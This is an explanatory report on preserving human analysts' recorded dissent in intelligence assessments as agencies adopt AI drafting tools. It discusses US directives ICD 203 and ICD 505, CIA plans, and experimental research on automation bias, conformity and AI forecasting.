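# Keeping human analysts' dissent visible when AI drafts the intelligence assessment

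## How analysts' disagreement is recorded, and what changes when AI writes the draft

An intelligence assessment is a written judgment about something a government needs to know but cannot see for itself, such as whether a neighbour's army is about to attack or how long a regime will last. In *AI and Expertise* (2026), Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, says policymakers delegate their senses and their sense-making to an intelligence service because they cannot sit in on another government's deliberations or watch its missile tests. Analysts often disagree with one another, so agencies have ways to record dissent and show readers of the majority's judgment that someone who knew the evidence rejected it.

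Those ways of recording disagreement developed around drafts that people wrote. Intelligence agencies are now building AI into the software that analysts use to draft, check and summarise their work. An analyst may therefore be objecting to a *model draft*, meaning an assessment, or its key judgments, that an AI system writes first and people then edit or approve. No colleague wrote the disputed sentence, though several may already have accepted it. Most of the published rules on the subject are American, so the American system is the one that outsiders can examine in detail.

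### From evidence to publication

Textbooks divide intelligence work into a cycle of collection, processing, analysis, production and dissemination. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* calls this scheme "an industrial-era artifact". Disagreement among analysts arises in the later stages. An analyst or a small team reads the available reporting (intercepts, agents' reports, satellite images, the foreign press), decides how far to trust each source, and writes a draft that opens with its key judgments. Supervisors then review the argument and sourcing.

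The draft then goes through *coordination*, in which other analysts or agencies review it and agree to it, change it or object. US law calls each agency or office in the intelligence community an *element*. The *product owner*, who is responsible for the assessment, decides the final text, and the agency sends it to its readers, known as customers. The main judgment then becomes the agency's *analytic line*, its current position on the question. Later products are expected to explain any departure from it.

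Many objections are rightly resolved during coordination. A reviewer points out a misread report and the drafter corrects it, or the two find wording that both can defend. Sometimes, though, everyone has seen the same evidence and their judgments still differ. There should then be a *dissent*, a disagreement with a main judgment that is recorded under the name of a person or agency, where readers can see it. By custom, a dissent is a footnote in a formal estimate, or a sentence or paragraph in the main text explaining who disagrees and why.

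The governing text is *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. Under the seventh of its nine standards of analytic tradecraft, "significant differences in analytic judgment" should be "fully considered and brought to the attention of customers". This duty also has a basis in statute. The standard's only example is a difference between two elements of the intelligence community, so it covers an analyst who disagrees with colleagues in the same office only if the provision is read broadly. The directive also provides for an *analytic ombuds*, an official to whom analysts can confidentially bring concerns about bias, politicization or poor method.

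Dissent is easily confused with *analysis of alternatives*. Under the fourth standard, which covers alternatives, products should identify and assess plausible explanations or outcomes other than the main judgment. An alternative can be included even if nobody believes it, whereas a dissent is a view that a particular analyst holds. Readers can therefore be given a thorough paragraph on alternatives without learning that the office's own specialist thinks one of them is right.

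### The probability scale and an invented case

A difference of judgment is visible only if both parties state their judgments in the same terms. ICD 203 provides a scale of seven levels of likelihood, each with two permitted wordings.

| Term | Permitted equivalent | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
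| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

ODNI distinguishes the likelihood of an event from confidence in the basis for the judgment, which includes the quantity and quality of the sources and the analyst's understanding of the topic. A product must not combine a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in one sentence, as in "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely," because a hurried reader may mistake "high confidence" for high probability. Because the two are separate, analysts can agree that an attack is unlikely but disagree about how good the evidence is, or trust the evidence equally but assign different likelihoods.

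In an invented case that this report will return to, two states share a disputed border, and a policymaker asks whether one will attack the other within 60 days. The AI-written draft says an attack is "unlikely" (20–45%). Colleagues who read the draft find it sound, but one analyst thinks an attack is "likely" (55–80%).

The two positions are between ten and sixty percentage points apart. They also fall on opposite sides of even odds, which may well matter to an official deciding whether to evacuate an embassy. The whole "roughly even chance" range lies between them, and a product owner who wants everyone's agreement by the end of the day will be tempted to choose it. That compromise would look reasonable but misinform the reader, because it would state a probability outside both ranges and hide the fact that the office had split.

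### What agencies have deployed

The CIA has given the clearest public statement of plans for using AI in analysis. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, Deputy Director Michael Ellis said on 9 April 2026 that the agency would put AI "coworkers" into its analytic platforms. He said they would "help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts against tradecraft standards", but would not do analysts' thinking for them. They would also sort incoming material and flag trends for people to examine. Ellis expected officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. The agency had run more than 300 AI projects in the previous year.

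Ellis also disclosed that the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Defense One reported only that AI generated the document. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) went further, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, relaying Politico, used the phrase "fully autonomous". Neither Defense One nor Semafor says what the report was about, who read it, or whether anyone reviewed it before release. The disclosure shows that the agency was willing to let a system write a whole report, but not how it would handle an analyst who disagreed with such a report.

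The coworkers were still only planned in April. Semafor gave a two-year timeline for putting them in all the agency's analytic platforms, and reported that both the CIA and Britain's MI6 were already using AI in 2024. ExecutiveGov (2026) reported in June that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery and maps, now requires AI proficiency across its workforce and has outlined uses for AI agents in intelligence workflows. In March, ODNI was working on a framework and standards to speed AI adoption, mainly in cybersecurity and other technical tools, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies' AI adoption* (2026).

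Tradecraft is catching up more slowly. Ellis has said analysts are experimenting with ways to evaluate, validate and cite what AI gives them. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It* lists open questions, including how much confidence a machine-generated insight deserves and how analysts should separate AI-enabled synthesis from human judgment. An ODNI standard signed in December 2024, which Federal News Network reported the following month, sets out how analysts must cite open-source and commercial data, including AI-powered services. Such a rule helps readers trace facts, but it doesn't help with judgments that a model drafted and a person left unchanged.

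Agencies are under pressure to adopt AI quickly. CIA Director John Ratcliffe (2026) argued in a speech of 30 June, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*, that the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach because none exists, and that it would "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go". His evidence was about purchasing, where buying a new technology and clearing it for security had often taken three years or more, by which time it was out of date. The agency now aims to complete most acquisitions in six months, and had completed nearly 400 in half a year. Schlickenmaier, a former CIA senior analyst, makes a similar case about analysis in *Software-Defined Intelligence*, arguing that customers' demands require radical change in how intelligence is made and that without it the community may "find itself obsolete before it knows it".

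The argument has force, because an assessment that arrives after the decision is worthless however carefully analysts coordinated it, and ICD 203 makes timeliness a standard. But faster procurement does not show that analysts can safely make judgments faster. Edmondson, a senior analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, argues in *Judgment Under Tempo* that platforms that reward speed and legibility gradually make deeper understanding and restraint harder to sustain, and that the damage rarely shows up as an immediate error. Dissents are vulnerable to this kind of loss because writing one takes hours and delays a product that everyone else has cleared, and nobody notices on the day if it is missing.

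Ratcliffe did add that "only people can decide which path to follow". But Insurance Journal's report on the speech (2026) noted that the guidelines on AI tools did not directly state how much human involvement their use would require.

### Where a model can set the default

A default is the answer that stands if nobody acts. In the border case, a model could set the default by writing the draft, checking the analyst's draft, or summarising what several agencies have already published, and each of these puts the dissenting analyst in a different position.

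When a model writes the draft, "unlikely" is on the page before the analyst opens the file, and changing it takes effort and an argument. Whoever writes the draft has always had this advantage, and human drafters can be stubborn too. But a human drafter had to reach a judgment before writing it down, and a colleague can ask how. With a model's draft, there may be no one in the office who formed a view of the border before reading the draft. Readers also tend to follow automated output even when the available evidence points the other way, which is known as *automation bias*.

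Agreement between elements is also harder to interpret when they use the same software. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, directs that AI tools be available across the national security agencies where possible, though it also calls for diverse suppliers. If two elements start from drafts by the same model and both arrive at "unlikely", their agreement looks like corroboration but may come from the shared model.

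Suppose instead that the analyst writes first and a tool then checks the text against tradecraft standards, as Ellis described. Under the seventh standard, a product should explain how its judgments differ from earlier ones. If the analyst writes "likely" where the analytic line has been "unlikely", the tool will correctly flag the departure. A draft that repeats the line can meet the same standard in one sentence. The sixth standard asks for a clear main message and internal consistency, so a crude checker could mark a dissenting paragraph as a fault because it is deliberately inconsistent with the main message. ODNI also asks analysts to be alert to the influence of existing positions and not to let earlier judgments constrain them unduly, but this is much harder to test automatically than whether an explanation is missing. Analysts who depart from the line may therefore bear the total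 burden of the flags, even if each flag is justified.

Dissent can be lost when an AI summarises published assessments. For example, five intelligence community elements might publish on the border. Three judge an attack unlikely, one gives roughly even odds, and the fifth says "unlikely" but includes its analyst's dissent. An official asks an AI assistant what the community thinks and is told only that an attack is unlikely. All five elements followed the rules and the dissent was published, but the official never learns of it. The analyst will probably never see the summary and so has no occasion to object.

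It is also unclear whether ICD 203 would apply, because its standards apply to analytic products and its text does not settle whether an answer generated on demand for a single reader is one. Ellis described using AI for drafting, checking and trend-spotting, and there is less evidence that agencies use it to merge finished assessments in this way. But commercial systems commonly offer this capability, and a rule that covers only drafting would not cover it.

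### The right to reject an AI finding

The rule that comes closest to protecting the analyst is in ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or ICD 505, which the office signed in January 2025. Section D.6 has the heading "Centricity of IC Personnel", IC being the intelligence community. Its provisions come to this:

- AI must support the decisions of the community's staff, who remain responsible and accountable for analysis, decisions and outcomes that draw on it.
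- Recipients must learn, for instance through a watermark, when AI produced or "substantially influenced" the data they receive, unless operational needs, the protection of sources and methods, or security prevent it.
- Staff must understand the appropriate use of each AI tool they work with, and answer for keeping to it.
- Where appropriate, staff must have the power to "review, challenge, and reject or replace" what an AI system finds or recommends.

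In the border case, the directive doesn't let anyone treat the model's "unlikely" as beyond challenge, so the analyst can reject it. But the right to reject an output doesn't include a right to have the disagreement published. Section D.6 gives the right to reject to staff in general, including the product owner. The product owner can therefore review the judgment the analyst rejected and keep it, and both will have acted within the directive. The assessment then goes out with "unlikely" at the top and no sign that anyone disagreed.

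The watermark notifies policymakers that AI had a large part in the text, which might prompt a useful question, but it does not show whether the people who checked the text agreed with it. Section D.6 also sets no threshold for substantial influence, so people in an office could reasonably disagree about whether a draft qualifies if the model wrote the key judgment and analysts rewrote everything around it.

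Other parts of the directive point analysts towards internal channels. ODNI requires each element to tell users how to give feedback on an AI system's performance and how to report concerns, including unintended bias in its output, to the appropriate oversight office. Those reports may improve the system, but they do not accompany the assessment. Provision D.7.c is more promising. It requires AI, when relevant, to be designed and deployed so that staff can adhere to analytic standards, including ICD 203. Because ICD 203 requires significant differences to be brought to customers' attention, a drafting tool with no place to record a dissent arguably falls short of D.7.c. This is an inference from reading the two texts together.

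### Whether ICD 505 is still in force

ICD 505 probably remains in force, although one of its main sources has been rescinded. It refers repeatedly to National Security Memorandum-25, an October 2024 order on AI in national security, and takes from it the minimum practices for managing AI risk. NSPM-11 rescinded that memorandum "and associated guidance" in June 2026. It also ordered a new policy on governing AI in national security systems within 90 days, by 3 September. The heads of the intelligence agencies must then align their own rules with that policy. No text of the new policy appears to be public.

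The better reading is that ICD 505 remains in force, although one could argue that it was "associated guidance" and was rescinded along with the older memorandum. The White House told agencies to update their existing policies once the new guidance arrived, which presupposes that those policies still existed. ICD 505 also cites its own legal authorities, chiefly the National Security Act and a 2022 intelligence authorization law, and section D.6 does not mention the rescinded memorandum.

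The public lists are consistent with this, though they are limited evidence. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* still includes ICD 505 in what ODNI describes as a library of active policies. But the page is now part of an archived website that the office no longer updates, and it carries a notice that policies are under review for compliance with executive direction. The Federation of American Scientists marks other policies as rescinded on its own list, but not this one.

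Section D.6 is likely to change. NSPM-11 makes commanders, directors and heads of agencies accountable for the lawful use of AI, and requires systems that people can monitor and correct. It has no equivalent of the power D.6 gives individual staff members to review, challenge and reject. A revised ICD 505 could keep or drop that power without contradicting the memorandum.

### Proposals from inside the community

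A researcher within the US intelligence community warned in June 2026 that generative AI differs from earlier tools because it influences an analyst's reasoning early, while the problem is still taking shape, and repeatedly after that. Fluent text sounds authoritative, so analysts may give it too much weight, and under a heavy workload they may accept it without much scrutiny. Junior staff may lose some of the discussions with mentors that help them develop judgment. Analysts may also drift towards the most common interpretation of events, contrary to the purpose of the community's standards on alternatives and dissent.

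Five recommendations accompany the warning:

1. Mark which contributions to a product came from AI, and describe the prompts behind them.
2. Reinforce or enforce requirements for dissent, devil's advocacy and alternative analysis.
3. Use several models together with human judgment, so that analysts do not all converge on the same answer.
4. Train analysts to recognise AI's errors, biases and overconfidence.
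5. Keep audit logs and hold after-action reviews, to find out when AI-derived judgments led to mistakes.

These are proposals, and being on the list does not put any of them in force. The first would go further than the notice in ICD 505, because it would let the policymaker in the border case see that the word "unlikely" itself came from a model. The second bears most directly on the dissenting analyst but is the least specific. It leaves open who may dissent, when, and whether the product owner can refuse to print the dissent. The warning behind the list is based mainly on theories of how people think with tools, and it includes no measurement of how often analysts accept a machine's judgment that they would not have reached themselves.

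## Why analysts defer to a model's judgment

Suppose the analyst in the border case approves the model draft after all, and the assessment goes out with "unlikely" at the top. The analyst may have come to believe it, or may still think an attack is likely but have decided that saying so would take too much time and trouble. The published assessment looks the same either way, but the remedies differ, because a rule that makes dissent safe and easy has no effect on an analyst who no longer disagrees. Experimenters have learned a good deal about how advice changes people's minds, but much less about people who keep their own view and stay silent.

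### Following bad advice and refusing good advice

The opposite of automation bias is *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject an automated system's output when it is better than one's own judgment. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tests future army officers for both, and calls its results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Its example of aversion is the 1988 shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the American warship USS Vincennes. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification and acted on their own mistaken judgment.

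The course director at the US Military Academy at West Point invited 529 cadets to take part in the experiment, and 236 completed it in May 2025. Kahn and colleagues compared these 236 with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had attended university. Those 702 had done the same task in 2022, as part of a sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries for Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023).

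Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds with a limit of seven or ten seconds. In most test rounds they gave an answer, saw a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, and could then keep or change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the recommendation was right. They also varied whether participants read that its source had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested. A *switch* occurs when someone first disagrees with the adviser and then adopts its answer. Switching from a right answer to a wrong one is the plainest form of automation bias.

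The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which participants could catch a bad recommendation by checking the aircraft against a guide.

| Measure | Cadets | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of the easier AI rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds where it was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
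| Did not follow right AI advice, as a share of the easier AI rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The third row is the most useful because it leaves out the rounds in which the AI was right, when nobody could have followed bad advice. On that measure, the cadets went wrong about one time in twelve and the public nearly one time in five. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the gap, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The groups answered three years apart, and the cadets knew more about AI and were far better at the task. The public scored 52% in the practice rounds, where guessing would have scored about 50%, so many of them had good reason to take advice from any source. The gap still remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores, age, sex, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it.

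Kahn and colleagues also conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias, at about 45% in both groups. That figure is probably too high. The percentages are shares of 516 rounds for the cadets and 1,592 for the public, which is roughly the number of easier rounds with any AI advice, right or wrong. If half the advice was right, the cadets "rejected" nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. Judging by their practice scores, most of them must already have had the right answer and so had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues caution that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer. Their experiment is therefore good evidence that people sometimes abandon a right answer, but it does not reliably measure how often they refuse a better one.

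Neither the cadets nor the matched members of the public switched significantly more often when the adviser was described as an AI than when it was described as a human analyst. But the cadets switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing. That is sensible if the testing covered the task in hand. An agency that announces that its drafting tool has passed validation should expect analysts to defer to it more, including on questions, such as the border, that the validation may never have covered.

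However, the participants saw a one-line verdict that no AI had produced, whereas a model's draft comes with reasons, citations and a confident tone. The experiment also could not detect errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. An analyst makes this kind of error when a draft leaves out a report of troop movements and the analyst doesn't notice.

### Contrary evidence that the analyst ignored or overrode

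An analyst can follow a wrong draft through weak or strong automation bias, which Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) distinguish in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* In the weak form, a person follows the system without consulting accessible evidence that contradicts it. In the strong form, the person has looked at that evidence, and may have reached an independent judgment, but follows the system anyway.

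Suppose an intercepted message in the border case shows the neighbouring state moving field hospitals forward. In weak automation bias, an analyst finds the draft well argued and never opens the intercept. In the strong form, an analyst opens it and concludes that an attack is likely, but approves "unlikely" on the assumption that the model has already taken the intercept into account. A drafting tool that put contrary reports next to each key judgment might well help the first analyst, but it would not help the second, who had already read the intercept.

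Jovchevski and colleagues count evidence as accessible only if someone with the expertise that the role requires could, with effort, recognise that it contradicts the system. Evidence that is technically available but unreasonably hard to reach doesn't qualify. If the intercept sat in a restricted file that the analyst was not cleared to read, following the draft might be a mistake, but it would not be automation bias.

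The evidence for the weak form comes from aviation and medicine. In a 1992 study by Mosier and colleagues, recounted by Jovchevski and colleagues, pilots in a simulated engine fire used an automated checklist that included an instruction to shut down the engine that was not burning. The cockpit instruments contradicted the instruction, but 75% of the pilots complied. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same error. Lyell and colleagues (2017) gave 120 final-year medical students a simulated prescribing system. In the simpler scenarios, wrong advice raised errors of commission (wrong actions) by 65.8% and errors of omission by 33.3% compared with no advice, partly because students looked up less of the information they needed to check the system.

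For the strong form, Jovchevski and colleagues rely on an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues (2025), in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 67 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, the experts abandoned their own independent assessment for a contrary recommendation. The change improved accuracy in 29 cases and replaced a correct evaluation with a wrong one in 38, or about 7% of all assisted estimates. Because the experts had relevant training and had formed their own view, they resemble intelligence analysts more than most experimental subjects do.

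Rosbach and colleagues did not control for confidence, so pathologists who deferred to the software may simply have been unsure. That could make their deference reasonable, but Jovchevski and colleagues argue that trust is excessive when it goes beyond what the system's actual performance warrants, however unsure the person feels. In their example, a loan officer is unsure about an applicant with irregular income and accepts the scoring system's high-risk label because the system has usually been right. The officer's self-doubt doesn't make this reasonable, because the officer knows that the system learned from data with too few such people.

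The reply works for loans and tumours, where someone eventually learns the answer, but it is harder to apply to intelligence. If the neighbour attacks after an assessment of "unlikely", the assessment may still have been sound, because "unlikely" allows up to a 45% chance. An office can observe that an analyst switched, but it would need a long record of resolved judgments on similar questions before it could say that its analysts trusted the model too much.

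Jovchevski and colleagues cite another experiment in which participants clearly acted against their own reading of the evidence. Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) had people study a stranger's earlier choices, then play a game in which they decided whether to cooperate with that stranger. Among participants who thought the stranger very likely to refuse to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% did when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged it. Advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect. This conflicts with the West Point results, where AI and human advisers had about the same influence. The tasks were very different, and nobody has yet shown which is more like intelligence analysis.

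### Editing the model's sentences

In most of these experiments, a person receives a verdict and accepts or rejects it. But analysts will often get the model's view as a draft to improve. Estimates stay close to the first figure a person sees, which psychologists call *anchoring*. An analyst who would have said 65% without a draft may start from the draft's "unlikely", raise it to "roughly even chance", and feel they have corrected it boldly.

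Research on writing assistants has mostly measured changes in opinion rather than in probabilities, but it also describes how writers experience the process. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat (2026) interviewed 19 people about writing with AI and traced ideas and opinions through 1,291 co-writing sessions. Reading and judging the AI's suggestions had become a central part of the work, replacing coming up with ideas and finding words for them. The writers did not notice the AI's influence. They felt in full control because they could, in principle, always edit the text.

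The official safeguard depends on that same ability to edit. ICD 505 lets staff reject or replace what an AI system finds, but that is of little use to an analyst who sees nothing to reject. Pfaff, the National Intelligence University researcher who made the five recommendations on AI in analysis, predicts that the analyst's role will shift from "sole sensemaker" to arbiter of what a machine has put together. The prediction appears in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, an essay that the CIA (2026) published in its journal. Bhat observed much the same shift in ordinary writers.

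Other experimenters have built a bias into the assistant to see whether the writer adopts it. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), which is mainly about gender bias in student writing, summarises several of these studies. In one from 2026, slanted autocomplete suggestions shifted users' attitudes towards the AI's favoured view, often without the users recognising it. Fisher and colleagues (2025) found that politically biased models could shift both people's opinions and how they allocated resources. But when Baumler and Daumé III (2026) had a model suggest words that ran against stereotypes, people writing stories with it still produced stereotyped ones. A specialist with years of settled views about the border may be just as hard to influence, whether the model is right or wrong.

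AI assistance also changes how readers respond to a text. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 2,939 people write paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI. Another 11,091 people read the paragraphs without knowing which had been written with AI, and described the writers. Those who had used AI came across as more opinionated and more competent. The writers objected to many of these distortions but still preferred the AI-assisted text after learning of them. In a further test with 8,798 readers, stronger distortion increased both readers' trust in the writers and the text's persuasiveness.

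In an intelligence office, the first readers are the colleagues who coordinate the draft. If the effect carries over from political opinion, a judgment the analyst holds weakly could sound firm to them, which would give them less reason to question it. The analyst might then take their agreement as confirmation.

### Working at the platform's speed

Edmondson's September 2026 essay, *Judgment Under Tempo*, concerns a slower process than any in these experiments. Edmondson describes the pressures as "structural rather than intentional". Nobody tells analysts to think less, but the digital environment has what the essay calls selection effects, in which some ways of working flourish and others die out. In the border office, for instance, an analyst who clears four drafts a day looks more productive on a dashboard than one who spends the day on a single doubtful judgment. After a few years,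 the office may have fewer analysts who spend that long on a judgment.

The essay argues from professional experience, and the experimental evidence on haste is less clear-cut. Rosbach and colleagues tested their pathologists with and without time pressure. The experts did not follow wrong recommendations more often when hurried, but when they did follow one under time pressure, their accuracy fell much further. For the border analyst, this would mean that a deadline doesn't make deferring to a wrong judgment more likely but does make the resulting error bigger, perhaps a move from "likely" to "unlikely" where an unhurried analyst would have stopped at even odds.

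That finding concerns minutes of work at a microscope, while Edmondson describes habits that form over a career, so the two do not contradict each other. The West Point experiment cannot settle the matter either, because every test round had a time limit.

Analysts may also fail to check a model's work because they are rushed, in which case the responsibility can lie with the office. Jovchevski and colleagues exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload from their definition of automation bias. If a supervisor allows 20 minutes for a draft that cites 200 reports, the analyst's failure to check them results from a staffing decision, and training the analyst to be more sceptical of machines would not address that cause.

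### Being the only one who disagrees

Several colleagues may have already approved a model's draft by the time an analyst objects to it. Psychologists distinguish two ways a group can change someone's answer. Under *informational* influence, a person takes the group's agreement as evidence that the group is right. Under *normative* influence, a person goes along with the group because they want to be accepted or fear being rejected.

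In the 1950s, Solomon Asch showed that a unanimous group can sway people even when it is plainly wrong. He put one volunteer among seven to nine accomplices and had everyone compare the lengths of lines, which is almost impossible to get wrong. On most rounds the accomplices all gave the same wrong answer aloud. Volunteers went along with them about 32% of the time, according to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), a study of conformity among AI systems that reviews the human research. When one accomplice gave the right answer, the rate fell to about 5.5%.

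Asch also varied the size of the group, and *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) reports that three opponents were enough to produce the full effect. Even volunteers who never gave way often explained, unprompted, why they disagreed.

Three colleagues who have cleared a draft can therefore put considerable pressure on an analyst who doubts it, and one colleague who shares the doubt may relieve much of that pressure. Asch's figures won't transfer to a question about an attack in the next 60 days, because his volunteers could see the right answer and were plainly wrong to yield. In the border case nobody can see the answer, and the views of three competent colleagues are real evidence. Conformity also depends on group identity. *LLMs Trust Their Own* describes a 1990 version of the experiment in which public conformity reached 58% when the majority belonged to the volunteer's own group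 and only 8% when it belonged to another. Analysts are presumably also more likely to go along with a model's draft when it circulates under their own office's name.

Researchers disagree about whether machines can exert the same pressure. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes two attempts to repeat Asch's experiment with robots in place of the accomplices. Brandstetter and colleagues found no significant conformity, but Salomons and colleagues, using a different set-up, did find it.

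Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, compared how people and AI influence moral judgments in a study of 165 participants. Each participant answered 18 dilemmas about whether to sacrifice one person to save several. A control group answered without any influence. Some participants joined a video call with six accomplices, four of whom answered before the participant did. Others first heard an AI that gave only answers, or one that added a sentence or two of philosophical justification. On 12 of the dilemmas, the accomplices and the AI gave answers that went against the usual moral view. The "AI" was a set of robotic voice recordings played by an experimenter.

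On the study's index, where a lower score means more conformity, participants averaged 1.12 with the six people, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that did not. A single AI that briefly justified its answers influenced participants about as much as the unanimous group did, and clearly more than the AI that gave no reasons. The comparison with the group is not quite equal, because the human accomplices were scripted to give only answers and might have had more influence if they had also given reasons. The difference between the two AI conditions matters more for model drafts, which nearly always include their reasons.

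Several models can also form a majority among themselves. In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 348 crowd workers predicted from short profiles whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed-dater wanted to meet a partner again. They then read advice from one, three or five AIs, each right 70% of the time, and predicted again. Participants were more accurate with three AIs than with one, but five brought no further gain.

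Tsuchiya and Baba found that people relied too much on AIs that largely agreed. A single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform, much as a single human ally did in Asch's experiments, while wide disagreement left participants confused. However, Tsuchiya and Baba let the level of agreement depend on the models' own predictions instead of assigning it, so the cases on which all the AIs agreed may have differed in other ways from the cases that divided them. They also cite an earlier study in which people did not treat agreement among AIs as a sign of reliability, but that study concerned social issues with no correct answer.

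When elements share a model, their agreement can look like corroboration to readers and may also put pressure on a dissenter. If three elements receive "unlikely" from the same model, an analyst who disagrees faces a majority large enough to produce the full conformity effect Asch found.

### From students and clinicians to intelligence analysts

None of these experiments tested working intelligence analysts. The participants were cadets, medical students, pathologists, pilots, crowd workers and members of the public, and most made quick decisions on questions with known answers. An analyst usually has hours or days, can ask for more reporting, and knows that colleagues will examine the argument. Many analysts also have years of experience in their subject, which should make a poor draft easier to spot.

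Experience is a less reliable protection against a model's errors than it seems. Dratsch and colleagues (2023, cited by Jovchevski and colleagues) found that wrong recommendations reduced radiologists' accuracy at every level of experience, though the least experienced were more likely to follow them. Mosier and colleagues (1998) found that experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission. A senior analyst may quickly spot a false statement about the border but be slower than a newcomer to notice that a whole category of reporting is missing.

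The tool's design also matters. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), as Jovchevski and colleagues report, concluded that automation bias increases when a system recommends a specific action instead of supporting analysis, and when it doesn't show users how confident it is in each case. A model that drafts key judgments is much closer to recommending than to supporting. A draft that follows ICD 203 would at least state a likelihood and a level of confidence, but this helps only if the stated confidence is accurate.

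The systems in these experiments are also far weaker than the ones agencies are now installing, and none could read a thousand reports and argue from them. Before 2025 they were mostly checklists, image classifiers and prescribing rules. Even among the recent studies, the West Point experiment used scripted verdicts, Venerina and colleagues used recordings, and Tsuchiya and Baba used simple decision trees with explanations by the language model GPT-4o.

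Better systems make fewer errors, but people may catch a smaller share of them. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Someone who checks 50 drafts and finds them all good learns to see checking as a waste of time. It would therefore be a mistake to plan as if a rate such as 7% or 8.3% applied to analysts. The experiments show that trained people sometimes give up correct judgments for a system's wrong ones, but how often this happens in an intelligence office is unknown.

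### Disagreeing in private and approving in public

Institutional incentives can also lead analysts to sign a model's draft when it hasn't changed their minds. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers about software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Many did not consider such tools particularly reliable, but preferred to use them because doing so reduced the personal and professional risk of their decisions. In American medicine, doctors who want to prescribe more than a monitoring system called NarxCare recommends may be flagged as "overprescribers", which can damage their reputation and even lead to the loss of their licence. Jovchevski and colleagues attribute both cases to institutional incentives, not automation bias.

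The incentives in the border office are just as lopsided. The analyst can accept "unlikely" by simply approving the draft, but to dissent must write out a case, explain the departure from the analytic line, delay the product, and defend the objection alone. If the office is wrong, everyone who approved the draft shares responsibility and can point to the model, whereas a dissenter who is wrong has held up the work for nothing and is personally identified with the mistake. Even an analyst who doesn't fear reprisal or especially trust the model can therefore rationally decide to approve the draft.

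A supervisor could find out whether the draft persuaded an analyst who approved it by asking the analyst, in confidence, for a probability. If the draft says "unlikely" and the analyst answers 30%, the analyst now agrees with it. If the evidence doesn't justify that change of mind, the remedy is to change how and when people see the model's answer. An analyst who answers 65% still disagrees with the draft and needs an easier way to say so. Training in the weaknesses of AI wouldn't help, because that analyst already distrusts the draft.

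The two kinds of deference also reinforce each other. In Asch's experiments, conformity fell from about a third of answers to about a twentieth when one person spoke up. An analyst who stays silent to save an afternoon makes the draft look unanimous, so the next colleague with doubts has no ally.

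## When a disagreement with the model is worth protecting

If an agency makes dissent safe and easy, analysts will raise mistaken objections along with sound ones. When the model is more accurate than the analysts, many of their objections will be wrong, and an office that acts on them will publish worse assessments than one that leaves the draft alone. Readers may also learn to skip dissents, including the sound ones. This argument for deferring to the model has become much stronger since 2025.

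### The case for deferring to the model

The best public evidence comes from forecasting contests, in which people and AI systems give probabilities for future events and organisers score them once the outcomes are known. The forecasting platform Metaculus sets a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI programs, or bots. The professionals won the summer 2026 round by 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). That is a statistical tie (p = 0.935), because two equally good teams would nearly always finish at least that far apart by chance. The professionals had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Although the teams tied in the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every bot.

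AI did even better in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on 20 August a bot called laertes was in first place, about 40 points ahead of the best human, and AI agents held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with a company that enters such agents, but had written a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. When the contest ended in September, AI systems took the top two places. No AI had won it before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

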